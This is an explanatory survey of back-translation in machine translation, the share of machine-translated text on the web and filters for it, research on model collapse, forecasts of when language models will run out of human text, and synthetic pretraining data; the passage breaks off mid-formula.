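Early neural translators had no separate language model, so they had no easy way to use monolingual text. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, solved this with back-translation. To improve an English–German system, a builder does the following:

1. Train a German–English system on the available parallel text.
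2. Take a sentence that somebody wrote in German. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) has this example: "Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde." It means that these competing principles of fairness underlie more than just the political debate.
3. Have the German–English system translate it. The result was "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate."
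4. Make a training pair with the machine's English as the input and the original German as the output.
5. Repeat this for millions of sentences, mix the pairs with the real parallel text, and train the English–German system on the mixture.

The English in step 3 wrongly says that the principles rest on the debate, when the debate rests on the principles. This does some harm, because somebody might want to translate that English sentence. But the German is still good German, written by a person, and German is what the network is learning to write. The new information comes from the German: words, phrases and topics that the parallel text may not contain.

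In forward translation, the English would be real and the machine would produce the German. Any mistake would then be in the German, which the network would train on as the right answer, and nothing in the pair would reveal the mistake.

Sennrich and colleagues started with 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs and added 3.6 million back-translated sentences. Their neural network's BLEU score rose by 2.8 and 2.9 points on two news tests. The same addition raised a phrase-based system's score by only 0.7, partly because that system already had the German text in its language model. The network also got better at forming German words that weren't in the parallel text. An estimated 75% of these words were natural before back-translation and 83% after, based partly on a German speaker's judgements.

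Errors on the input side turned out to matter little. Sennrich and colleagues back-translated the same German text with three versions of the German–English system:

| BLEU of the German–English system | BLEU of the resulting English–German system |
|---|---|
| 22.3 | 26.0 |
| 25.0 | 26.5 |
| 28.3 | 26.6 |

The English–German system scored 23.6 without back-translation, so even the worst back-translations brought most of the gain. All the English–German scores are for several saved versions of a network combined.

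New text accounts for only part of the improvement. For Turkish–English, with only 320,000 sentence pairs, back-translating new English text raised BLEU by an average of 2.7 points. Back-translating the English side of the existing parallel text, which added no new English, raised it by 1.7. The network had been memorising its small training set, and a second Turkish version of each sentence made that harder. Sennrich and Zhang later got large gains on small collections by adding dropout, which also counters memorisation.

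This may also explain a result that seems to contradict the case against forward translation. In *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020), a network gained 10.5 BLEU points from training on its own unfiltered translations. This more than doubled its score, so it must have started below 10.5. A network that weak probably had a lot to gain from anything that reduced memorising, and better settings might have helped as much.

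### Hundreds of millions of sentences

Sennrich and colleagues had used only a small sample of the available German text. For *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, researchers at Facebook started with 5.2 million English–German sentence pairs and back-translated 226 million German news sentences, which gave them 45 times as many pairs. BLEU rose from 29.4 to 32.7 on the 2017 news test and from 42.4 to 44.9 on the 2018 test. The number of pairs had doubled about five and a half times, so the gain was roughly 0.5 to 0.6 points per doubling. Och had reported about the same rate for language-model text in 2005, although for a different language pair and a very different kind of system.

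How the system chose its back-translations mattered a great deal. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial translations at each step and ends with a sentence close to the most probable one. Sampling instead picks each word at random according to its probability. If the network gives "conflicting" a probability of 60%, "contradictory" 30% and "competing" 10%, beam search will nearly always write "conflicting", while sampling will write each word in roughly those proportions.

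The researchers compared several methods by adding 24 million back-translated sentences from each. They also measured how well an n-gram model of human English predicted each method's output. The model's perplexity on real English was 75.

| Method of back-translation | Average BLEU on five tests | Perplexity of the English |
|---|---|---|
| No back-translation | 31.0 | |
| Beam search | 31.8 | 72 |
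| Sampling from the ten likeliest words | 32.9 | 87 |
| Sampling from all words | 33.5 | 500 |
| Beam search with random errors added | 33.4 | 2,824 |

The English that looked most like human writing helped least. Sampling sometimes added things that weren't in the German, such as "Mr President" at the start of one version of the sentence about fairness. The random errors, which were deleted, blanked-out and reordered words, were cruder still.

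The researchers' explanation was that beam search produces English that is too regular, so the network quickly learned to predict the German from it and then had little left to learn. Sampled English exposes the network to many ways of saying the same thing, as text from real users would.

With only 80,000 real sentence pairs, the result reversed, and beam search worked better than sampling. The German–English system trained on those pairs scored just 13.5 BLEU, so its output was already full of errors, and sampling's random choices made it worse. With 640,000 pairs, sampling worked better again.

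The same study directly compares synthetic and real parallel text. Starting from 640,000 sentence pairs, the researchers added either the rest of their parallel text or the same German sentences paired with machine translations into English. The synthetic text produced 83% of the real text's gain on news and 67% on a mixture of parliamentary and web text. Back-translated news did almost as well on the news test as the real parallel text, most of which came from other domains. The 83% and 67% shares are much higher than the third that Schwenk's forward translations achieved, but Schwenk used a different kind of system and started with a smaller collection.

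### Repeated rounds and labels

Once back-translation has improved the English–German system, that system can back-translate English text to improve the German–English one. The German–English system can then produce better back-translations for training the English–German system. *DiDi's Machine Translation System for WMT2020* (2020) describes this as joint training in both directions. *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Koehn and colleagues, 2018) reported gains with both large and small amounts of parallel text, including the best published scores on the 2017 German–English and English–German tests.

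Later rounds of back-translation probably add little when the first back-translator is already decent. In the experiment by Sennrich and colleagues, the German–English system that scored 28.3 had trained on synthetic text. Using it to back-translate, instead of the system that scored 25.0, amounts to one extra round and improved English–German translation by 0.1 points. There is more room to improve when the first system is poor.

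In 2019, Isaac Caswell and colleagues at Google proposed a simpler refinement, which is to put a tag at the start of each machine-written input sentence so that the network can distinguish synthetic pairs from real ones. It can then learn German from the synthetic pairs without treating real English like machine output. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) report in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* that Caswell and colleagues argued that random errors also help because they mark a sentence as synthetic. If so, the variety of sampled English may matter less than the Facebook researchers thought.

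*Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) reports one English–German comparison in which tagging the synthetic text added 1.9 BLEU points to ordinary back-translation. Training on the synthetic text first and the real text afterwards did better still. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which covers translation between some 200 languages, used separate tags for mined text, neural back-translations and statistical back-translations, and this worked better than a single tag or none. The statistical back-translations were often poor but still helped, perhaps because their errors differed from those in the neural ones.

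### Tests made of translated sentences

News test sets used to mix sentences originally written in the source language with sentences originally written in the target language, which people had translated to create the input. A back-translated training pair also has a translated input and an original output, so it resembles the second half of the test. If back-translation improved results only on that half, it was mainly making systems better at recovering original text from its translation, which few users need.

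Graham and Haddow (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommended leaving target-original sentences out of tests, and the field's annual competition did so that year. BLEU seemed to confirm the worst fears about back-translation. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, measured how much it changed the scores of strong systems, and also had professional translators rate the output:

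| Direction | BLEU, source-original | Rating, source-original | BLEU, target-original | Rating, target-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

The ratings are in standard deviations of each rater's scores. The raters compared each translation with the source sentence and didn't know which system had produced it. They gave higher ratings with back-translation in every case, and the gain was larger on source-original sentences, where BLEU mostly fell.

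Edunov and colleagues blamed the reference translations. When a sentence was originally written in the source language, its reference is itself translationese, and BLEU gives higher scores to output that resembles the reference. Back-translation had taught the systems to write more like people writing in their own language, which could not raise BLEU on these sentences. Native speakers who saw only the output also found the back-translation systems more fluent. For English–German, they preferred the back-translation system 50 times out of 100 and the other system 33 times.

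They then tested whether these systems have a special advantage on translated input. Human translators translated the references back into the source language, producing a translated version of each original sentence with the same reference. Using these versions as input instead of the originals raised BLEU by 6.0 to 11.5 points for systems without back-translation and by 6.4 to 12.1 for systems with it. The gains for the two kinds of system differed by less than a point in every translation direction, too little to explain gaps of 6 to 10 points.

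Bogoychev and Sennrich found a smaller benefit for French–English. On naturally written French, back-translation lowered BLEU on all six tests, while forward translation, with the better of two systems producing it, raised BLEU on five. Four native English speakers then rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5:

| System, on naturally written French | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel text only | 4.18 | 3.87 |
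| With back-translation | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| With forward translation | 4.10 | 3.60 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Forward translation had raised BLEU but produced the least fluent English, as expected from a network trained on machine-written output. However, the comparison was somewhat biased against forward translation, because Bogoychev and Sennrich generated all their synthetic text by sampling, which in forward translation puts random errors in the text the network learns to produce. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other.

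Both studies show that back-translation makes output more fluent, even on original text. The evidence that it makes translations of original text more accurate is weaker. Facebook's raters judged correctness and completeness, but fluency may have made a sentence seem more correct to them. The earlier gains of around three BLEU points came from tests that mixed both kinds of sentence, so they are a poor measure of what an ordinary user gained.

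### Text from larger models and the share of synthetic text

A developer can now ask a large language model to write the missing side of the parallel text for a smaller translator. The smaller system then trains on another model's output instead of its own, which researchers call distillation, so even forward translation can teach it new words and idioms. Bogoychev and Sennrich found that forward translation depends more than back-translation on the quality of the translating system, so a strong language model is a better choice for it than the small translator itself.

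However, the errors are still on the output side. In the 2025 competition, systems often produced Swahili when asked for Maasai, and a small translator trained on such translations would learn to do the same. Having the language model translate real Maasai text into English would avoid this, because the output side would be human writing. But this requires a supply of Maasai text and a model that translates from Maasai better than into it.

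Builders also have to decide how much synthetic text to use. Sennrich and colleagues tested the extreme case of a blank synthetic input. They paired it with German sentences and gained about half a point when blank and real inputs were equally common. They could not raise the share of blank inputs much further, because the network then began to ignore the sentence it was supposed to translate.

Back-translation allows a much larger share of synthetic pairs, but not an unlimited one. Only about 2% of the sentence pairs in Facebook's largest collection were real translations. The researchers trained the network on each of these 16 times as often as on a synthetic pair, so real translations made up about a quarter of the pairs it processed. With 24 million sentences generated by sampling, they had found no need to repeat the real pairs, but systems trained on beam-search output did much better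 when the real pairs appeared more often.

Synthetic text also seems to lose value faster than real text as its amount grows. The exponents that Bansal and colleagues measured imply that each doubling of real parallel text removes about 18% of the loss that more text can remove, and each doubling of back-translated text removes about 13%, until the network's size limits further gains. At those rates, halving that part of the loss takes about 12 times as much real text, or at least 32 times as much back-translated text.

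## Machine-translated text on the web and the risk of training on it

A builder who uses back-translation knows which sentences a machine wrote and can keep them on the input side. Web pages usually don't label machine-translated text. In Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), Och estimated that Google Translate handled about a million books' worth of text a day, roughly what all the world's professional translators produced in a year. People probably read most of this output once and discarded it, but website owners published some of it, and programs that mined the web for parallel text then collected it.

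### How much machine translation the builders found

Google's researchers had already noticed the problem. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) searched pages that Google's mining program had matched with English ones for the code of plug-ins that translate websites automatically. Pages with this code supplied 50.6% of the mined text for Tagalog, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician. These figures leave out machine translations that people pasted in by hand.

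In *Building a Web-based parallel corpus and filtering out machine-translated text*, Antonova and Misyurev (2011), at the search company Yandex, checked 245 matched Russian and English documents by hand. They judged that 87 of them, containing about 35% of the sentences, were machine-translated. They also noticed that machine translations are often easier to align with their sources than human ones, so mining may collect a disproportionate share of them.

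*MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora* (Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis, 2011), from Microsoft, gives estimates of how much of all the web text in a language was machine-translated, whether or not it had a matching page in another language. The estimated share was 52% for Lithuanian, 50% for Latvian and 47% for Romanian, but only 13% for Hungarian and 12% for Estonian. These figures came from an earlier study that the team never published, so they are hard to check.

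### Google's hidden mark

Venugopal and colleagues feared that a system trained on its own translations would reinforce its own errors. They proposed marking the translations so that Google could recognise them later:

1. For each source sentence, the system produces 100 candidate translations.
2. A secret hash function turns each candidate into a string of bits. The same text always gives the same bits, but they look random, and about half of them are 1s.
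3. The system chooses a candidate with many 1s, as long as its translation score is not much worse than the best candidate's.
4. To test a document from the web, a program hashes its sentences and calculates how likely unmarked text would be to have at least as many 1s. If the probability is below 5%, it leaves the document out of the training text.

Suppose a document has 20 sentences and the hash gives each one 10 bits. Unmarked text would have about 100 ones among the 200 bits, and the chance of 113 or more is just under 4%. If the system has two equally good translations of every sentence and always picks the one with more ones, the document will average about 118.

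In tests on French, the program recognised 85% of the marked text, and the marking lowered BLEU by 0.2 points. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, it recognised over 90% with the same drop in BLEU. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of unmarked text.

Changing a single word gives a sentence completely different bits. Venugopal and colleagues therefore also tried hashing every sequence of three to five words separately, so that an edit would affect only the sequences around it. This lowered detection in French to 77%. A mark based on single words would survive editing even better, but a few very common words would supply most of the bits, and if those bits happened to be 1s, ordinary documents would look marked. The researchers did not test the mark on edited translations. It also can't identify text translated by other companies' systems.

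### Detecting and removing other systems' translations

Antonova and Misyurev detected machine translations by retranslating the source text with a phrase table, keeping the phrases in their original order, and making the result as close as possible to the translation on the web. A phrase-based system can come close to another such system's output, but usually not to a human translator's, so a high BLEU score between the two versions suggests that the one on the web is a machine translation. With a BLEU cutoff of 33, the filter kept 90% of the human-translated sentences, and 94% of the sentences it kept were human translations. In a sample from the final corpus, the share of machine translations had fallen to about 5%.

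They then trained one phrase-based system on a million filtered sentence pairs, and another after replacing 35% of those pairs with ones the filter had rejected. Across both translation directions and three sizes of language model, BLEU changed by between +0.06 and −0.16, a negligible amount. But both systems used language models trained on the filtered text, so the machine translations could do harm only through the phrase table.

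Rarrick and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 hand-checked document pairs for each language pair. It used clues such as the web address, the words on the page, and whether numbers and punctuation matched on both sides. They added the web text to a smaller collection that they trusted:

| Web text added | Latvian, mixed test | Latvian, news | Romanian, mixed test | Romanian, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
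| Best-scoring million pairs | 30.1 | 14.4 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Random million pairs | 25.4 | 14.6 | 32.2 | 22.5 |
| All pairs (about 2.5 million) | 29.7 | 15.2 | 42.1 | 22.9 |

Filtering clearly helped only for Latvian, on a test that mixed several subjects, where the best million pairs beat the full 2.7 million. On news in Latvian, Romanian, German and Japanese, the filtered text did worse than a random sample of the same size.

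Rarrick and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise a page's subject as well as whether a machine had translated it. The word "argument", for example, usually appeared on pages about software, which a company would have paid someone to translate, so the filter favoured software over news. The filter also discarded rare words. When they put back the rejected sentences that contained them, the Romanian system beat the unfiltered one by half a point on news, but the other systems did not improve.

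Both filters threw out machine translations regardless of direction, which was probably wasteful. Of the Russian–English sentences that Antonova and Misyurev checked, 22% had been machine-translated from English into Russian and 12% from Russian into English. The 22% may be worth keeping to train a system that translates Russian into English, because the translation errors are in the input, as in back-translation.

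### Sentences that exist in many languages

More than a decade later, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues at Amazon and the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for machine translation in a much larger collection. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), they started from the mined sentence pairs of CCMatrix and linked pairs that shared a sentence, so that an English sentence and its Spanish and Portuguese translations, for instance, became one group. The resulting groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences.

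Of the sentences with a known translation, 57.1% were in groups that covered at least three languages. Most web text has no known translation. In the underlying crawls, only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences had one.

The larger the group, the worse the translations seemed to be, according to a neural network that estimates quality without a reference:

| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Average quality score | English sentence length, in characters | Opinion and conversation |
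|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

For the last column, linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 sentences from large groups that the linguists had classed as opinion or conversation. Most came from articles that took little effort or knowledge to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. The researchers inferred that website owners were producing such articles in English and machine-translating them into many languages to earn advertising money. Sentences in the ten languages with the least text were in groups of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. If large groups are mainly machine-translated, then so is much of the web in the languages with the least text.

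The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence was machine-translated. People also translate some texts, such as the Bible and European Union documents, into many languages, and poor human translations would lower the quality score too. The collection may contain too much machine translation, because the network used to match sentences scored machine translations as closer to the source than human ones, by about 2.8% on average. The builders of ParaCrawl, another mined collection, provide some independent support. They told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins eliminated most of their text in smaller languages that popular translation systems cover.

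The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so the 57.1% figure is weak evidence about today's web. Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection that would allow the same analysis.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

Language models now write web pages too, so the concern about contaminated training text has spread beyond translation. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of models trains on text from the one before, the models first lose the rare cases in the original data and later produce output that has little in common with it. They called this model collapse.

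Rare cases disappear first because the text a model generates is a finite sample. A phrase that should occur once on average in that text has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. If it doesn't occur, a next model that learns only from that text and can't generalise has no way to recover it. By Zipf's law, a large share of the distinct phrases in any collection are about this rare.

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on new articles was 34. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for nine generations. Without any original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth-generation model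 continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models generated their text with beam search, whose output had been too regular in most of Facebook's back-translation experiments. Some of the damage may therefore come from beam search rather than from training on generated text in general.

### Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution

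In a much simpler model of the process, we draw n numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and calculate their mean and variance. We then draw n new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, discard the old numbers, and calculate again.

The variance of a sample, when one divides by n, is on average slightly smaller than that of the distribution it came from, because the sample's own mean lies closer to its numbers than the true mean does. The expected variance is therefore

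expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

Dividing by n − 1 removes this bias, and Shumailov and colleagues did so in their proof. The variance averaged over many runs then stays constant, but the variance in each run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Suppose, for example, that each round multiplies a quantity by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 0.75 of its starting value. A few runs grow enormously and keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink.

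Now suppose that the new numbers join the old ones and each round uses them all. By round k, the newest numbers are only 1/k of the total. Working through the same calculation, round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), which soon becomes almost exactly 1. With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance as a share of the original is:

| Rounds | Old numbers discarded | Old numbers kept |
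|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.984 |

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Collapse or Thrive?* that, with n numbers per round, the share in the last column approaches sin(π/√n) / (π/√n), which is 0.984 for n = 100 and 0.843 for n = 10. The mean also stops drifting, even though the original numbers eventually make up almost none of the data.

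### Keeping the original text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that discarding old data is unrealistic, since nobody deletes the existing web when a new model comes out. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The loss on unseen stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the earlier ones.

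Keeping everything also gives later models more text. To check whether this explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replacement data grow at the same rate, and the models still got worse, but more slowly. They got similar results for models that generate the shapes of molecules. With images of faces, the error still rose a little when they kept the old data, and details such as glasses disappeared. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the text experiment included no human writing.

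They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy examples. Each round, the fitted formula generates new examples, with fresh noise. If these replace the old ones, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after n rounds is n times the first round's. If the old examples stay, round i supplies 1/i of the data, and its noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then

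first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first error.

A bounded error is reassuring, but it doesn't mean that the added text is worth anything. With the same quantity of real examples instead, the error would fall roughly in proportion to 1/n:

| Rounds | Generated examples replace old ones | Generated examples added | Real examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
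| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

In this model, 99 rounds of generated data leave the builder worse off than the first round alone. Back-translation avoids this problem because it adds real target-language text, whereas the regression receives no new information after the first round.

### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), the Stanford group behind much of this work, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, so researchers could disagree about whether the same graph showed it. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

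Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on discarding the real data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) clarified in *Author Correction* that their mathematics assumes each generation trains only on the newest model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues still took the loss of rare cases seriously. Average error can stay stable while a model gets worse at uncommon words or small languages, because those contribute so little to the average.

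According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. This is compatible with the bound on the error, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse, much as noise in the translations raised the floor of Bansal's learning curves. But the theorem is about simplified models, and it can't hold for every kind of synthetic data, since Facebook's translation system improved with far more than 0.1% synthetic text.

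Kazdan and colleagues found that a little synthetic data lowered the error when real data were scarce, but any amount raised it when real data were plentiful. They also tested training on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool of real and synthetic data, as a developer might do who can't train on everything. The models got worse than with the full pool, but much more slowly than when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and the error usually levelled off.

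*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from each other. It finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, if that other model learns only from stable sources. By that reasoning, training on old web pages from a translation system that learned from human translations is less dangerous than a loop in which each new system trains mainly on the last one's output. The old pages still contain the old system's mistakes, however.

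Checking the text before training on it may also help. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, and proposed having the model check its own output. Ueffing's confidence score was a simple version of this self-checking. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* uses an outside checker, either a person or a better model, which adds information the first model lacks. For languages like Maasai, where even the human ratings were unreliable, a good outside checker may be as hard to find as more text.

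## Today's forecasts that language models will run out of human text

Developers who keep their original human text can avoid the worst of model collapse, but keeping it doesn't give them more. Language models have improved partly because each generation trained on more human writing, and since 2022 researchers have tried to forecast when developers will run out. These forecasts, like Zollmann's 2010 remark about translated text, are about text that developers can use, so they depend on training methods as well as the size of the web.

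### The supply of text and the demand for it

The best-known forecast is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI. They revised it in 2024. The revised version estimates the supply in four steps:

1. Google's index, which stands in for the searchable web, has about 250 billion pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.
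3. Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on, judging by how much filtering gave the best results in experiments.
4. Developers can train on the same text several times, which is worth about as much as having three to five times more of it.

With middle values of 20% for quality and 4 for repetition, the usable stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. A summary of the revised study, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, estimates the stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

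For the demand, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Four more years at that rate gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion

The full forecast combines this trend with a projection of computing power, because training sets can't keep growing if developers don't have enough of it to process them. Its median date for a single training run to use the whole stock is 2028, and the likely range is 2026 to 2032.

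Even a large error in the estimated stock of text would not move the date much. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only ln 10 / ln 2.4 = 2.6 years longer. The growth rate matters more. At 1.5-fold a year, training sets would take more than eight years to grow from 10 to 300 trillion tokens, instead of about four. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring the date forward by about a year.

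The 2022 version counted high-quality text separately and forecast that developers would probably exhaust it before 2026, while low-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections such as books and articles, and that repeating the same text a few times in training did little harm. Both findings implied a larger usable stock of text. In May 2026, Epoch AI's web page for the 2024 version by Villalobos and colleagues still gave a forecast of 2026 to 2032.

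Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training would probably get around the shortage, so they didn't predict that progress would stop. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%.

Ilya Sutskever was more definite in December 2024, in a NeurIPS talk about the translation network that he, Vinyals and Le had published ten years earlier. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because computers keep improving but there is only one internet. He suggested that synthetic data, AI agents and more computation when a model answers might come next.

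### A shortage of Chinese text

Text in one language can run short long before the web as a whole does. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If Chinese had the same share of the 510 trillion tokens, it would have 6.6 trillion, or about 5 trillion after the adjustments for quality and repetition. That is half of what the largest models trained on in 2024.

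Much of the shortage comes from developers' lack of access to existing text. WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, don't share their text with outside developers, and Stan reports that publishers are adding bans on AI training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's social platforms held about a quadrillion tokens and its messaging apps about as many, but thought that using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

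The calculation overstates the problem, since a Chinese model can learn programming or physics from English text. It needs Chinese text mainly for the language itself and for subjects that people write about mostly in Chinese.

### Training on the same text again

The allowance for repetition in the forecast comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. They trained about 400 models on varying amounts of repeated text and fitted a formula for how much new text the repetition was worth:

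D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have done as much good. The fitted constant R* is about 15.4. If a developer has 100 billion tokens and trains on them four times, R is 3 and

D′ = 100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 373 billion

So four passes are worth nearly as much as 400 billion tokens of new text. After that the value of each pass falls quickly:

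| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.64 trillion |

On this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues could have multiplied their estimated stock of text by up to 15. They chose 5, which takes between five and six passes over the text according to the formula, because reaching 15 would waste a great deal of computation.

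Like other fitted curves, this one depends on how the models were trained. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With standard settings, more passes over the text and larger models eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised it. The researchers then increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength. They also combined the predictions of several separately trained models.

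They estimated that these changes together would match the standard method trained on about five times as much text. That figure is a projection to unlimited model size, but smaller models can get some of the gain. A single model trained to imitate the combined models kept 83% of the benefit of combining them, at an eighth of their total size.

Kim and colleagues' result resembles that of Sennrich and Zhang, who found that on small translation collections, more dropout gave much of the improvement that had seemed to require more text. But Kim and colleagues used a collection over a million times smaller than the stock of human text in the forecast, and they relied on fitted curves to argue that the gain would last at larger sizes.

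### Text written by language models

Developers could not pay enough people to write the additional text they need. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Language models produce text far more cheaply. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

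When a language model trains on generated text, any mistakes are in the text it learns to write, as in forward translation. One way to limit the damage is to have a model rewrite human-written pages, so that the facts still come from people.

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a model rewrite noisy web pages in several styles, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers, and trained new models on the originals and the rewrites together. Training was about three times as fast as on the originals alone. With the same amount of computation, perplexity on a varied collection of other text improved by more than 10% on average.

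Training on rewritten text can also work better than repeating the original. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot compared the two by training models on encyclopaedia text and testing them on short factual questions. Models trained for ten passes over the original text answered 23.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.4% for ten passes over one rewritten version and 28.9% for a single pass over ten different rewritten versions. The facts were the same each time, so the improvement came from the different wording. A second, machine-made Turkish version of each sentence had helped Sennrich and colleagues' translation network in a similar way.

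*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is the largest study of mixtures of synthetic and ordinary text. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models for it. Training only on web pages rewritten by a language model was no faster than training on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as ordinary text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Synthetic textbooks did worse than rewritten pages, and training on them alone raised the loss on many kinds of text. Using a rewriting model much larger than eight billion parameters didn't reliably help.

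These speed-ups reduce the computation needed for training, but they don't multiply the stock of human text by five or ten. If the best share of rewritten text is 30%, it adds less than 50% to a developer's ordinary text. It may add more when the alternative is a twentieth pass over the same pages, but a comparison with plentiful web text can't show whether it does.

### Training on tasks with checkable answers

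Some synthetic text contains information that the model writing it did not have. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It answers 398 in 60% of its attempts, gives the correct answer, 408, in 30%, and answers something else in the rest. If a developer trains the model on 1,000 of these attempts, it will on average keep answering in the same proportions. But a simple program can do the multiplication and throw out the 700 wrong attempts. Training on the other 300 makes 408 more likely, along with the steps that led to it.

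The program's verdict on each attempt is new information from outside the model. If the chance of a correct attempt is p, the average information in a verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

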